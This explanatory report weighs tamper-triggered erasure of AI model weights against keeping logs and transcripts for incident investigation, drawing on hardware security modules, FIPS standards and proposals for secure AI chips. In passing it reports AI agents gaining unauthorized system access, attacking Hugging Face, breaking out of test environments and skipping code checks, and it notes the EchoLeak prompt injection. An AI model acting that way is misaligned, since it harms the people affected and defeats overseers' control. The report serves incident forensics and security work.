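# Tamper-triggered erasure versus preserving evidence after an AI safety incident

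## What is erased, what is kept, and why do the two aims conflict?

Tamper-triggered erasure is a security measure in which a device destroys its own secrets when it detects an attack. Devices that protect cryptographic keys for banks and governments have worked this way for decades. If someone forces the case open, the device wipes the keys before the intruder can read them. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda from the security firm Irregular, the RAND Corporation and others, proposes similar protection for artificial intelligence. A hardened module would hold an AI model, detect intrusion and destroy its keys under attack. The erasure starts when a sensor reading, software alarm or command triggers it, and in principle the trigger could also be a sign that the model itself is doing harm.

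Much of the evidence investigators need after an incident was stored on the machine that wiped itself. How much the two aims conflict depends on what the device erases and whether another copy exists elsewhere.

### What there is to erase

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that training adjusts until the model performs well. Anyone who holds the weights can run the model on their own machines and under their own rules. The weights are stored in files on disk and last as long as someone keeps those files. When the model runs, they are loaded into the memory of accelerators (the specialised chips that do the arithmetic). A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved during training, which developers keep so they can return to an earlier state. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) counts weights and checkpoints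 among the most stable evidence after an incident, which their holders can easily recover but no one else can access.

As a model processes an input, it computes temporary numbers called activations. Serving software keeps many intermediate results for the text read so far in a key-value cache, so the model doesn't have to recompute them for every new word. Activations and cache are held in accelerator memory, and neither lasts long. *KVCache Cache in the Wild* (2025) reports that at one large cloud provider, 99 percent of cache entries from business workloads lasted 97 seconds or less. AI agents, which use software tools to work through long tasks, have longer sessions, but *When Fancy Eviction Fails* (2026) still reports short cache lifetimes that end with the session. The caches it describes are 24 to 120 GiB per accelerator, or up to 12 TiB in shared pools. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call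 recovery of this layer largely aspirational with current tools, unless someone installed a way to capture it beforehand.

That loss is limited, because a person with the full text and the same weights can recompute the cache, since requests that begin with the same text produce the same cache entries for that text, give or take small numerical differences between machines. But recomputing the cache would not reveal whether an attacker had altered the memory directly.

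The full text comes from the transcript, which records one run of the model: its inputs, outputs, written reasoning and tool use. System logs record activity around the model, such as who logged in and which program opened which network connection. Both exist only if the operator switched logging on, and they last as long as the operator's policy allows. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) reports that the AI developer Anthropic at the time kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years where it had detected a breach of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers agreements under which they kept nothing unless the law required it.

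Two cryptographic tools, encryption and hashing, matter for what follows. Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the key, a short secret number, can unscramble it. Destroying every copy of the key makes the data practically unrecoverable, even though the scrambled file is still on the disk. This is called cryptographic erasure. It doesn't erase the data a running model is using, because that data sits unencrypted in accelerator memory during computation, as Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) point out in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft standard for laboratories that face state attackers. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and changing a single bit of the file gives a different fingerprint. A hash can't restore a lost file, but it can show whether a surviving file is identical to the lost one.

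### A sealed server at a customer's site

Suppose a company runs an AI agent on a sealed server in its own building. The model has one trillion weights at one byte each, so they take up 1 TB. The model's developer keeps a backup of the weights at a central site, under a separate key. The company's data is not allowed to leave the building, so the transcripts and system logs exist only on the server.

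The case is invented, but similar products are on the market. According to Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership* (2026), customers can run Anthropic's Claude models in their own data centers, on equipment that Amazon operates, and the model's provider has no access to customer content. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure* describes how a provider can keep control of weights on hardware it doesn't own. A key service releases the key to the weights only to a server that proves it is running approved software. The server must then renew its authorization at set intervals. Under the draft specification, if the authorization lapses, the server must stop serving the model and wipe its key.

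| On the sealed server | Copy elsewhere? | After a full wipe |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, 1 TB | Yes, the central backup | The developer restores them, if the backup matches |
| Transcripts and system logs | No | Gone |
| Activations and key-value cache | No | Gone; mostly recomputable, but only from the transcript and the same weights |

A run of a million tokens (word fragments, about four characters each in English) takes up about 4 MB as plain text, 1/250,000 of the size of the weights. The weights are the largest item on the server and have a backup, but the small text file that an investigator would ask for first has none.

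Sealing causes problems even before tampering triggers an erasure. Gekker and colleagues say that organizations hold back from deploying confidential AI workloads partly because they are unsure how to respond to an incident without inspecting the protected area where the model runs.

### Theft, intrusion and misbehaviour

"Incident" covers at least three different events, and erasure does something different in each.

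Physical tampering is the classic trigger for erasure. Someone drills into the case, clips a probe onto a memory line or steals the whole server. Thiergart and colleagues observe that makers of commercial accelerators leave physical attacks out of their threat models, so the hardware offers little resistance by itself. Erasure is most useful here, because a thief who tries to read the data after the wipe finds it scrambled. But the wipe also destroys the transcripts and any trace that the intruder left in memory. That loss may be acceptable after a burglary, because nobody suspects the model of anything and the broken case can still be examined. The developer may never learn, however, whether the thief read something before the wipe finished.

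*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), a design study for AI chips whose use outsiders could verify, distinguishes two levels of protection. If the aim is only to detect tampering, tamper evidence is enough: an enclosure that shows damage and leaves everything in place. If an attacker could extract secret keys or keep using the chip in violation of its rules, the device needs tamper response, which in this design permanently disables the chip before the attacker succeeds.

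A remote intruder comes in over the network, with a stolen password or through a software flaw, and tries to copy the weights out without touching the case. Copying 1 TB over a one-gigabit-per-second link takes a little over two hours. Thiergart and colleagues would lengthen this time with a physical limit on outgoing bandwidth wherever the weights are, so that theft fails even if the other defences have failed. Erasure would stop a copy in progress, as would unplugging the network cable, but neither would recover what has already been copied. Erasure would also destroy the login records and memory contents that investigators could use to work out how the intruder got in and where they went next, and the intruder may still be inside other servers. The containment steps that Gekker and colleagues suggest to AI providers, such as isolating the model's network endpoints and revoking access,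 do not destroy this evidence.

Another kind of incident is harmful behaviour by the model itself. The agent deletes the customer's records, moves money without authority, or breaks out of a test environment, as agents did in several incidents of 2026. Thiergart and colleagues treat misaligned models (models that pursue ends their developers did not intend) as a distinct form of insider threat, since such a model might sabotage research or copy itself out, though their draft has no measures specific to it yet. Erasure ends the run for certain and removes one copy that might have spread, but stopping the program and cutting its network access would normally do the same. Erasure also guards against someone restarting that copy, but it badly damages the investigation. After a theft, the model's behaviour is irrelevant, but here it is the subject of the investigation, and the weights and the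 transcript are most of the evidence.

These events are easy to mistake for one another. In the EchoLeak case of 2025, researchers showed that an email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, reveal private data without any action by the user. The cause is the person who sends the email, though from outside it looks like the model is misbehaving. Ezell and colleagues explain that establishing how and why the assistant complied would require logs showing the email and the intermediate prompts, the model's written reasoning, and documentation of the defences and the later patch. The public advisories left such details out. Identifying the kind of incident requires records, and an automatic trigger fires before anyone has read them.

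### One copy or the last one

When the sealed server is wiped, the developer loses very little of the model, because it can deliver a new machine and load the backup. The customer loses the only account of what the agent did there. If the agent had been approving invoices for a month, nobody can now review its reasons for approving them.

This assumes that the backup matches what the server was running. If an insider had altered the weights on the server, or the customer had trained the model further on its own data, the server would have held the only copy of the version that did the damage, and investigators testing the backup would be testing a different model. A hash of the server's weights, recorded elsewhere before the wipe, would reveal the mismatch but could not restore the altered version. The example also gives the backup its own encryption key, because if the backup and the server's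 copy shared one key, a trigger that destroyed every copy of that key would erase both.

A developer might take the much bigger step of wiping every copy after deciding that a model is too dangerous to keep. People could still read any surviving transcripts, but nobody could test whether the model would do the same thing again, or whether changing one line of its instructions would have changed what it did. Ezell and colleagues note that reconstructing an incident can require the same model version in the same runtime environment.

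Dehghantanha and Homayoun illustrate the difference with an invented case in which an agent at a financial firm steers clients toward a fraudulent product. The model's provider still has the weights and training data, and traces the behaviour to poisoned training examples with high confidence. The regulator has only the outputs and learns that the provider has since updated the model, so the regulator's finding stays at low confidence. A routine update, rather than an erasure triggered by an alarm, put the original model out of the regulator's reach. Keeping the weights makes it possible to attempt a rerun but doesn't guarantee a faithful one, since the result may also depend on random seeds, the documents the agent could look up and the state of its tools.

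### The case for each side

The argument for erasure is that theft of weights is permanent. Gekker and colleagues put the cost of training a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars, and a thief gets the result without doing the research. Safety matters as much as money, because the limits on what a model will help with are often in the weights themselves, and further training on relatively few examples can remove them without reducing the model's capabilities. A user who tricks a model with a clever prompt gets harmful answers for a while, but a thief gets an unrestricted model to copy and pass on. No investigation can recall the stolen model, however good its evidence. Losing one server's logs, by comparison, means losing knowledge about one incident. Gekker and colleagues acknowledge that erasure does not stop an attacker from training an imitation on a model's outputs, which requires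 no access to the weights.

Preserving evidence can help protect people from other copies of the model. If the agent on the sealed server did harm because of a fault in the model, the backup and the replacement server have the same fault. Erasing one copy does not protect anyone from the others, but finding the cause might. Causes are hard to find even when all the evidence is intact. When an update in April 2025 made OpenAI's GPT-4o flatter its users excessively, even OpenAI could only hypothesize that changes which looked beneficial individually had combined badly. Ezell and colleagues also cite a test in which one of OpenAI's agents cheated by skipping checks on its code, and its written reasoning showed the plan. Such reasoning does not always accurately show how a model arrives at its actions, which is a reason to keep the weights and logs as well.

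The two aims often concern different data. The thief wants the weights, and investigators don't need the server's copy if it matches the backup. The aims conflict when the thief and investigators want the same data and only one copy exists. Examples include weights that someone altered on the server and the contents of accelerator memory at the moment of the alarm. Transcripts can also fall into this category because they contain the customer's confidential records, which a thief may want more than the model. If the thief is already at the machine, any delay that gives investigators time to save such data also gives the thief time to take it.

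## How does tamper-triggered erasure work?

The best-documented tamper-responding device is the IBM 4758, a card that plugs into a server and went on sale in August 1997. It is a hardware security module, a hardened device that stores cryptographic keys and does the computations that use them, so that even the server's owner cannot read the keys. The card contains a small computer with a 66 MHz processor, 4 MB of working memory and 2 MB of flash memory, which keeps its contents without power. *Building a high-performance, programmable secure coprocessor* (Smith and Weingart, 1999), written by two of the card's designers, describes how it detects and responds to an attack.

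### The mesh and the sensors

IBM wrapped the card's inner cover in several layers of a flexible grid of conductors. A circuit monitors the grid and reacts if a conductor breaks, two conductors touch or the conductivity changes. The conductors are not metal and closely resemble the material around them, so they are hard to find, let alone bypass. Data and power travel through a thin flexible cable that comes out between the folds of the wrapping, because an ordinary connector would leave a hole. IBM then embedded the package in a potting compound (a filler that sets around the parts). The compound is so similar to the conductors that cutting through it without damaging them is nearly impossible. An outer metal shield reduces the electromagnetic signals that leak out.

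An attacker who can't get through the mesh can try to make the erasure fail. At low temperatures, the memory chips that hold the keys can keep their data even after the circuit cuts their power, and ionizing radiation has a similar effect. The card therefore has sensors for both, and erases its keys before the cold or radiation can preserve them. Voltage is a separate risk because a processor running outside its specified range can make errors, and an attacker may be able to use one to get past a security check.

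Some of these conditions also occur in normal use. The supply voltage falls whenever someone switches the server off, and a badly ventilated server gets hot. In *The IBM 4758 Secure Cryptographic Coprocessor*, IBM engineer Weingart (1999) therefore separates operating ranges from damage ranges. The card stops and waits when a condition is outside its operating range, and triggers erasure when it is outside its damage range.

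| Condition | Response of the IBM 4758 |
|---|---|
| Mesh broken, shorted or changed | Erase |
| Supply voltage too low to operate | Hold the processor in reset |
| Supply voltage above the upper limit | Erase |
| Battery low | Warning |
| Battery failure | Erase |
| Temperature above the operating limit | Hold the processor in reset |
| Temperature above the storage limit | Erase |
| Temperature below a preset minimum | Erase |
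| Significant ionizing radiation | Erase |

Light is not on the list, though later designs add it. Petrie and Aarne's proposal for AI chips, discussed below, includes lasers among the things an enclosure should sense.

### The erase circuit

The card keeps its most important secrets in a small static RAM, a type of memory that holds data only while it has power. A battery supplies that power when the server is off. The same battery runs the sensors and the erase circuit, so the card is as well protected outside a server as it is in a running one.

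When a sensor trips, the circuit switches the memory's power connection from the supply to ground. At the same moment it isolates the data, address and control lines, because current entering through them could keep the memory powered. It also destroys the contents of the working memory and holds the processor in reset. The circuit does all this without the processor. Dyer, Lindemann and colleagues (2001), in *Building the IBM 4758 Secure Coprocessor*, write that a software response would be unreliable and too slow. Smith, Perez and colleagues (1999), in *Validating a High-Performance, Programmable Secure Coprocessor*, explain that overwriting the data instead of cutting the power would require energy that nobody can guarantee will be available in every kind of attack.

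IBM's papers describe the response as near-instant but give no figure. Petrie and Aarne put the response time of active sensing closer to milliseconds. No step in the sequence saves a copy of anything before the erasure. A design that saved a copy first would have to rely on the processor, the power supply and the data lines while all of them were under attack.

### What is left on the card

The erasure does not affect the flash or the permanent read-only memory, so the programs stored there survive. Any encrypted data in flash also survives, but the keys to it are erased. According to Dyer and colleagues, a damaged card might still run its old application, but it could no longer prove that it was a genuine 4758.

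That proof depends on a private key, which the card generates in the factory and keeps in the battery-backed memory. The card signs messages with this key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signatures. Investigators can therefore still check receipts that the card signed and sent out before the alarm. They can't check data read from the flash after the alarm in the same way, because the card can no longer sign anything new.

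Cold storage or a clumsy battery change can erase even a card that nobody has attacked. IBM wanted to rescue such cards, but Smith and Weingart explain that this was hard because, once the secrets are gone, a skilled attacker can inspect everything that remains and build a modified card that looks the same. They call telling the two apart "basically unsolvable". Their compromise was a revival command that first destroys any remaining secrets. The card then has no certified key until a trusted authority issues a new one, which can carry a warning about the card's history. IBM (1998) includes the command in its published security policy for the card but notes that it did not offer revival for production cards.

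Smith and Weingart also distrusted physical inspection. They feared that an attacker could open a card, alter it and reassemble it well enough to fool trained analysts. The person unpacking the card would probably lack the skill to notice the tampering, and might be the attacker. Manufacturers have the skill but may not want to be liable for declaring a compromised card safe.

The sensors also detect only physical attacks. *Extracting a 3DES key from an IBM 4758*, a University of Cambridge web page, describes an attack that extracted a key through the card's software without disturbing the mesh. The page reports no known physical attack on the card. An intruder who reached the sealed server from the previous section over the network would not trigger its sensors either.

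### What the standards require

A bank that buys such a card can't drill into it to check the mesh, so it relies on a laboratory that tests the design against a standard. The US standard is FIPS 140-3, *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules* (National Institute of Standards and Technology, 2019). It takes its technical requirements from the international standard ISO/IEC 19790 and has four levels. The summary below combines *Physical Security* (2024), a primer from the chip maker AMD, with an overview from the testing company atsec (2019).

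| Level | Tamper evidence | Tamper response | Environmental protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None; production-grade parts | None | None |
| 2 | Required, with an opaque covering | None | None |
| 3 | Also individually identifiable seals | At removable covers and doors; strong enclosure or coating | Protective circuits or laboratory testing |
| 4 | As Level 3 | Over the entire enclosure | Protective circuits, plus protection against induced faults |

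A Level 2 device can comply without erasing anything. A Level 3 device must respond when someone opens a cover, but it need not respond when an attacker cuts through a solid wall. Only Level 4 requires an envelope like the 4758's mesh. AMD describes the response as immediately zeroizing (deliberately destroying) all secret keys and similar data that are stored unprotected. A device can therefore leave encrypted secrets in place if it destroys the key that decrypts them.

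Environmental protection means that the device stays secure when its temperature or voltage goes outside the normal range, whether accidentally or deliberately. Level 3 lets a manufacturer show this by testing. Smith and colleagues judged exhaustive testing impractical for any device with more than one complex component, and built protective circuits instead.

The 4758 earned the first Level 4 certificate in November 1998, under the original version of the standard. The hardest hardware issue was agreeing on the largest hole that someone could make without triggering the sensors. A laboratory can test a requirement of "no undetected penetration" only against holes that known tools can make. IBM, the laboratory and NIST eventually settled on a specification based on the best drilling technology of the time. The full certification documentation came to nearly 1,000 pages.

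IBM also sold a Level 3 version. IBM (2000) then announced a faster generation with 32 KB of battery-backed memory, again in versions aimed at Level 4 and Level 3. Level 4 devices have remained rare. Petrie and Aarne counted four in April 2025, sold by IBM and a company called Private Machines.

The previous US version, FIPS 140-2, was retired on 21 September 2026, when its remaining certificates moved to historical status, according to Secure Controls Framework's compliance guide *What is FIPS 140-3 and how does it replace FIPS 140-2?*. The 2025 edition of the international standard, ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection*, keeps the four levels and replaces the 2012 edition on which FIPS 140-3 was based. NIST warns that conformance alone does not make a module secure.

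### Destroying a key instead of a terabyte

A circuit can clear only a small memory this quickly. The weights on the sealed server take up 1 TB, about 30 million times the 32 KB in the later 4758. They have to go on ordinary disks or flash drives, and Dyer and colleagues point out that no tamper-responding hardware can guarantee enough power to erase flash. They therefore encrypted whatever went into flash and kept the key in battery-backed memory. Smith and Weingart note that the encrypted data can even go on the host computer's disk. The protected storage can then be as large as that disk, and the circuit still has to erase only the key.

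For cryptographic erasure, the 1 TB file of weights would arrive at the sealed server encrypted and stay encrypted on its drives. A security module inside the case would hold the 32-byte key. At start-up, the module would make the key available, and the server would decrypt the weights into the memory of its accelerators. If someone then forced the case open, the module would erase the key by cutting the power to its key memory.

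Destroying a 32-byte encryption key is nearly instant, while overwriting 1 TB of weights at 5 GB per second takes 200 seconds. A thief who pulls the power cable 10 seconds into overwriting leaves with 950 GB of the weights intact. Pulling the cable doesn't prevent the key from being destroyed, because the erase circuit has its own battery. Without the key, the thief would have to search among roughly 10<sup>77</sup> possible keys.

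Copying the transcripts and system logs off the server would take little time, but if one key encrypts the whole drive, erasing that key makes them unreadable along with the weights. The 4758's designers advised developers to structure their software around the fact that tampering destroys the battery-backed and working memory but not the flash. On the sealed server, whoever assigns files to keys decides in advance what an erasure will destroy. With separate keys, the logs and transcripts could remain readable after the weights are erased, and a later section covers designs that use this approach.

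### What the erasure does not reach

Destroying the key does not affect the unencrypted weights in accelerator memory, so the accelerators could keep answering requests until someone stopped them. A complete response therefore has to clear that memory too, as the 4758 does with its own working memory.

Overwriting is much quicker in accelerator memory than on a drive. Petrie and Aarne give the memory bandwidth of Nvidia's H100 accelerator as about 3 TB per second. If sixteen of them shared the 1 TB of weights equally, each would hold 62.5 GB and could in principle overwrite it in about a fiftieth of a second. But the accelerators would have to be working and under the defender's control at that moment. IBM avoided that dependence by cutting the power. Doing the same to the accelerators is simpler than overwriting, but their memory does not go blank at once.

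Traces of data that survive in memory after erasure or loss of power are called data remanence. In the best-known experiments, reported in *Lest We Remember* (2008), Halderman and colleagues at Princeton cut the power to ordinary computer memory and measured how fast the contents decayed. At normal operating temperatures, the data disappeared completely after 2.5 to 35 seconds, depending on the machine. When they cooled the chips to about −50 °C, fewer than 1 percent of the bits had decayed after ten minutes. In liquid nitrogen, 0.17 percent had decayed after an hour.

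These results apply only partly to AI accelerators. The experiments used memory modules that anyone can move to another computer. Accelerators use the same basic type of memory, but the manufacturer bonds it into one package with the processor, so a thief would have to read it in place or take the package apart. The effect of errors also depends on the data. At one byte per weight, a 1 percent bit error rate would alter nearly 8 percent of a model's weights. The stolen copy might be useless, or the thief might be able to repair it. The experiments concerned encryption keys, so they do not show which is more likely.

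The static RAM that holds the keys has the same problem. Many security devices erased the keys if the temperature fell below −20 °C, because this memory was thought to keep its contents without power below that point. Sergei Skorobogatov of Cambridge tested this in *Low temperature data remanence in static RAM* (2002) and concluded that the rule no longer held for newer chips, some of which kept data for a significant time even at room temperature. A sensor set to −20 °C could therefore trigger erasure too late.

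A memory cell that stores the same value for a long time can also keep an imprint of it after the power has gone. Keys are especially exposed to this because they rarely change. To counter this, the 4758's software periodically inverts the stored bits. Smith and colleagues still found it "quite difficult" to guarantee that the contents of RAM were gone.

Another gap is that other copies of the key may exist. The server may have loaded the key into its main memory to decrypt the weights. If a remote key service supplied the key, as in the draft specification from the Agentic AI Foundation, the service may still have it. The wipe then locks the server, but whoever holds the other copy can still unlock the surviving file. A developer may want that option, but a thief who has taken the encrypted drives can keep them and try to steal the key from the service years later.

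### Proposals for AI chips

The most detailed plans for adapting these methods to AI hardware come from work on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG. FlexHEG is meant to let an AI developer prove how it has used its chips, or commit to rules about how it will use them, without revealing its models. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposes putting each accelerator and its memory in a secure enclosure with a small processor that checks the data going in and out and can block it. Physical tampering could disable that processor, so the enclosure has to reveal tampering or respond to it.

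Petrie and Aarne accept tamper evidence for verifying past use, as long as nobody can tamper with a large number of devices unnoticed. IBM's engineers concluded otherwise, but they faced a different problem. A single 4758 may hold a bank's keys, so one undetected break-in is a disaster. Training a leading model takes many accelerators, so inspectors who visit a data center can detect large-scale tampering without finding every altered chip. It also helps that the inspectors are not the owners, whereas IBM had to assume that the person examining the card might be the attacker.

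A promise about how a chip will be used in the future is harder to protect. An owner who openly breaks the enclosure leaves plenty of evidence but gains an unrestricted accelerator. Erasing the keys is not enough, because the chip might still run with new software. Petrie and Aarne's tamper response therefore disables the chip permanently.

When the purpose is to keep data secret, they instead require that the device delete all data and keys, and that someone learn of the tampering so that nobody trusts that accelerator later. They suggest that each accelerator regularly send a signal that all is well, and that staff investigate any that miss one. A missed signal would at least give investigators an approximate time for the event, stored outside the wiped device.

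The proposed enclosure derives from IBM's. A conductor runs back and forth through the walls, and a circuit measures its capacitance or resistance. Another approach fills the enclosure with radio waves and detects changes in how they reflect, though that prototype was tested only with metal probes. Other sensors would detect radiation, laser light, voltage glitches and rapid temperature changes. Several sensors could trigger the response independently, so an attacker could not defeat the system by disabling one. A battery keeps the sensors running without external power, and in the 2024 design, losing the battery also triggers the response.

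One variant needs no battery. It uses a physically unclonable function, which derives a key from tiny irregularities in a piece of hardware, in this case the enclosure wall. Drilling through the wall changes the irregularities, so the device can no longer produce the key. But generating the key may take seconds, which is too slow against some attacks unless the device also has active sensors. The key also passes through ordinary circuits whenever the device uses it, so an attacker who could probe those circuits could read it.

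Heat is the main obstacle to copying the old design. Dyer and colleagues reported that even the 4758's sealed package made it hard to remove heat, which limited how fast the components could run. Nvidia's B200 accelerator gives off up to 1,200 watts. Petrie and colleagues calculated that an older, 700-watt chip surrounded by a solid copper wall 2 cm thick would be about 42 °C hotter than the outside of the wall, so it would reach about 62 °C if the outside stayed at 20 °C. Other options are a sealed loop of liquid that carries heat to the wall, and a metal foam that lets air through but gives a probe no straight path.

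A larger enclosure around a whole server tray or rack would be easier to build, because it would not need to fit one particular chip. But accelerators fail often, and nobody can open the enclosure to replace one without defeating its purpose, so the operator would have to install spares from the start. An attacker who broke into one enclosure would also gain many chips.

Petrie and Aarne list several ways to disable the chip:

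- Capacitors could send a destructive voltage through critical components. This needs no change to the chip itself, so it would suit existing accelerators.
- Antifuses, tiny switches that close permanently when a voltage is applied, could be spread through the chip by the thousands or millions, so that setting them would stop it from working. The manufacturer would have to design them in, and the 2024 report leaves open whether an attacker could repair them with automated equipment.
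- A small amount of reactive material could destroy the chip with heat. They regard this as more experimental, and the 2024 report raises safety concerns.

Disabling a chip and erasing a key deprive an investigator of different evidence. Disabling an accelerator loses the contents of its memory, including the key-value cache, but a transcript on a separate drive remains readable if its key survives. Erasing the key makes the transcript unreadable even if every chip still works. The 2024 design both wipes the secrets and disables the accelerator.

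*Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs*, a 2025 talk at the security conference BSides Las Vegas, went further and tested the physical destruction of graphics processors, the most common type of AI accelerator. It argues that destroying a chip protects against key extraction and tampering in transit with a stronger guarantee than erasing its keys. Of eight tests, four destroyed the chip and one knocked it loose. In the other three, the chip survived or the effect was unclear. The talk describes the approach as suitable for immediate deployment, but leaves safe containment, certification and integration with tamper sensors to future work. Without these, the tests show that destruction is possible under some conditions, but they don't demonstrate a working tamper response.

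### What exists in late 2026

Engineers have built and sold tamper-responding modules for cryptographic keys for nearly three decades, and using such modules to protect larger encrypted files relies on the same tested principle. The parts for AI accelerators are at very different stages of development. In August 2024, the FlexHEG group was working on a demonstration unit made from off-the-shelf components, at under $5,000 per unit, with the AI processor accounting for most of the cost. Petrie and colleagues did not intend the demonstration unit to meet all their security requirements. By April 2025, there was also a prototype that monitored an accelerator through its power consumption. The tamper-evident enclosure was still a future project, and the self-disabling accelerator existed only as a design. A hardened, self-erasing module for AI models was still a proposal in 2026, according to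 the research agenda by Gekker and colleagues.

It is also unclear how well an enclosure would hold up against a government. Petrie and Aarne report that nobody has publicly broken the current Level 4 devices from IBM and Private Machines, although someone did break an older IBM model. They still think state attackers can probably defeat the best enclosures available, but find the cost per device hard to estimate. That cost matters a great deal to an attacker who wants to evade a rule on AI training and has to open thousands of chip enclosures, but less to a thief who may only have to open one to get a model's weights.

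Time is a further constraint. Petrie and Aarne estimate that if manufacturers built the mechanism into the accelerators themselves, the new chips would displace the old ones in leading AI development 3.7 to 7.9 years after a manufacturer starts work. Even if work had started in April 2025, this would not have happened before the end of 2028, and Petrie and Aarne wanted large-scale deployment by 2027. Adding enclosures to existing accelerators would be faster, but it would leave more opportunities to separate the chip from its protection or to divert it before anyone installed the enclosure.

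## What do investigators need after an AI incident?

A tamper-responding device erases its keys before anyone can consider what an investigation might need, so its designers have to work out in advance which lost evidence would matter to investigators. That depends on how long each kind of evidence lasts and which question it helps answer.

### Which evidence disappears first

Investigators of ordinary computer crime collect the shortest-lived evidence first. Their usual guide, an internet engineering document called RFC 3227, starts with the processor and memory and ends with archives. Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose a similar nine-layer order of volatility for AI systems.

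| Layer, from most to least volatile | What recovery depends on |
|---|---|
| 1. Accelerator memory: activations, key-value cache | Capture tools installed before the incident |
| 2. Context window: the full text given to the model | Software that logs or intercepts it |
| 3. Network traffic and tool calls in transit | A recording that was running at the time |
| 4. Main memory of the host computer | A memory image, and tools to interpret it, which are immature |
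| 5. Logs of requests, responses and routing | Whether anyone switched logging on |
| 6. Document store that the agent searches | A snapshot from before the documents changed |
| 7. Saved records of the agent's actions, and its long-term memory | Agent software that keeps them |
| 8. Weights and checkpoints | Access to whoever holds them |
| 9. Training data and its history | Access to the original developer |

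The context window is the text a model works from at a given moment. Software assembles it from the operator's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's request, retrieved documents and the results of earlier tool calls. A log of only the conversation with the user can leave out most of that text.

The ranking describes how evidence decays when nobody destroys it on purpose, so a tamper response changes the order. If the sealed server from the first section uses one key for its whole drive, erasing that key makes the logs, the agent's saved records and the local weights as volatile as accelerator memory. Only the training data is safe, because the developer never put it on the server.

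Dehghantanha and Homayoun also point out that the weights and training data, which last for years and often explain the cause best, usually stay with the developer. The party first harmed is therefore often the least able to find out what caused the incident.

In their hypothetical case, a financial firm deploys an agent that steers clients toward a fraudulent product. The firm, which is the harmed party, has the prompts, the document store and the records of tool use. It can show that a suspicious entry in the document store does not reproduce the behaviour by itself, and that the transaction checks ran as configured. That rules out some explanations, but only the model's provider can examine the poisoned training examples that caused the behaviour.

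The mismatch is weaker when the cause is in the input. If a malicious email misled the agent, the firm that holds the full context window may be better able to find the cause than the provider. In the case of the sealed server, the customer has the transcripts and the developer has the weights and training records, so neither can explain much without the other.

### What to keep before anything goes wrong

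Ezell and colleagues sort the causes of an incident into three groups. System factors include training, the system prompt and the code that connects the model to its tools. Contextual factors include an unclear task, a faulty tool or a web page with hidden instructions. Cognitive errors are mistakes the agent makes while handling the task, such as overlooking an input or choosing a bad plan. The term does not imply a human-like mind.

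Different records can reveal different causes. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok brought up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, and the company attributed this to a change in the system prompt. Someone could find that change by comparing the old and new prompts, without access to the weights. The model's written reasoning, its actions and the timestamps can be relevant to all three groups.

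Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers and the companies deploying agents retain:

- complete inputs and outputs, for the model and for every other component, such as a filter that screens its answers;
- timestamps, anonymized user and session identifiers, and the identity of each component;
- a change log for each model version, covering its training data, human feedback, learning methods and surrounding code;
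- the state of each tool before, during and after the agent used it, such as the contents of a shopping cart.

Investigators also want the model version, random seed and sampling settings, mainly to reconstruct the incident. Tool state needs a separate record because activity logs can omit it. For example, an agent's browser screenshots may not show that the user agreed to a data policy in an earlier session.

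*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) adds that investigators need organizational records, such as documented safeguards and approvals. A transcript can show that an agent had permission to move money, but not who granted it or what risks they considered. The paper also warns that current agents' memory systems may not be good enough for tracing an incident.

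Complete logs are expensive and contain private data, so Ezell and colleagues suggest a default retention period that developers extend when an investigation needs it. They would also keep logs longer where mistakes are more likely or more harmful, as when an agent handles money. But a default period works only if someone notices the incident before the logs are deleted. Anthropic assessed four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorized access to outside systems during security tests. One happened in January 2026, but Anthropic didn't discover it until August. Deleting its transcripts after 30 days would have destroyed the evidence months before then.

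Even a large archive can lack basic information. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined about 1,300 transcripts after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each run but no times for individual actions. OpenAI said it could not reconstruct these within the available time and computing budget, so the investigators estimated them and checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. Recording a time for every action would have taken almost no storage, since a timestamp is about eight bytes. Most transcripts were also missing small pieces, partly because the agents' isolated environments had been reset.

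### The access METR asked for

*How independent researchers could investigate AI propensities after misalignment incidents* proposes outside investigations. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models for dangerous capabilities, published it on 28 July 2026. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarizes the questions and the access METR considers necessary.

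Investigators should establish which models took part, which safeguards were active and how the agent's reasoning changed during the incident. They should also find out whether the agent tried to deceive people, whether several copies colluded, and whether it would have done something worse in other circumstances. METR also wants them to look for the cause in training, including whether particular training runs rewarded the behaviour and whether it appeared suddenly, and to assess whether the developer's planned fix would address that cause.

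To answer these questions, researchers would need to run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations. They would also need to interview staff and have access to either complete transcripts or the environments the agents worked in. METR wants them to search the training data with automated classifiers, for instance to count how often similar incidents happened during training. A more thorough investigation would include ablations, which remove part of the training data to see how the behaviour changes. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, though a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner.

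According to The Decoder, METR asks for the less volatile kinds of evidence, not for saved activations or any other contents of accelerator memory. A developer can keep the requested evidence without special equipment.

| Evidence | Question it helps answer | Can anyone rebuild it after a wipe? |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript, with the full context window | What did the agent read, write and do? | No |
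| System logs and tool state | What changed outside the model, and who else was involved? | Only partly, from other organizations' records |
| Snapshot of files and documents | What situation should a rerun start from? | Only if copies exist |
| Weights and settings | Would the model do it again, and what would stop it? | Only from another copy |
| Activations | Does its internal state fit its stated reasoning? | Usually, from the weights and exact text |
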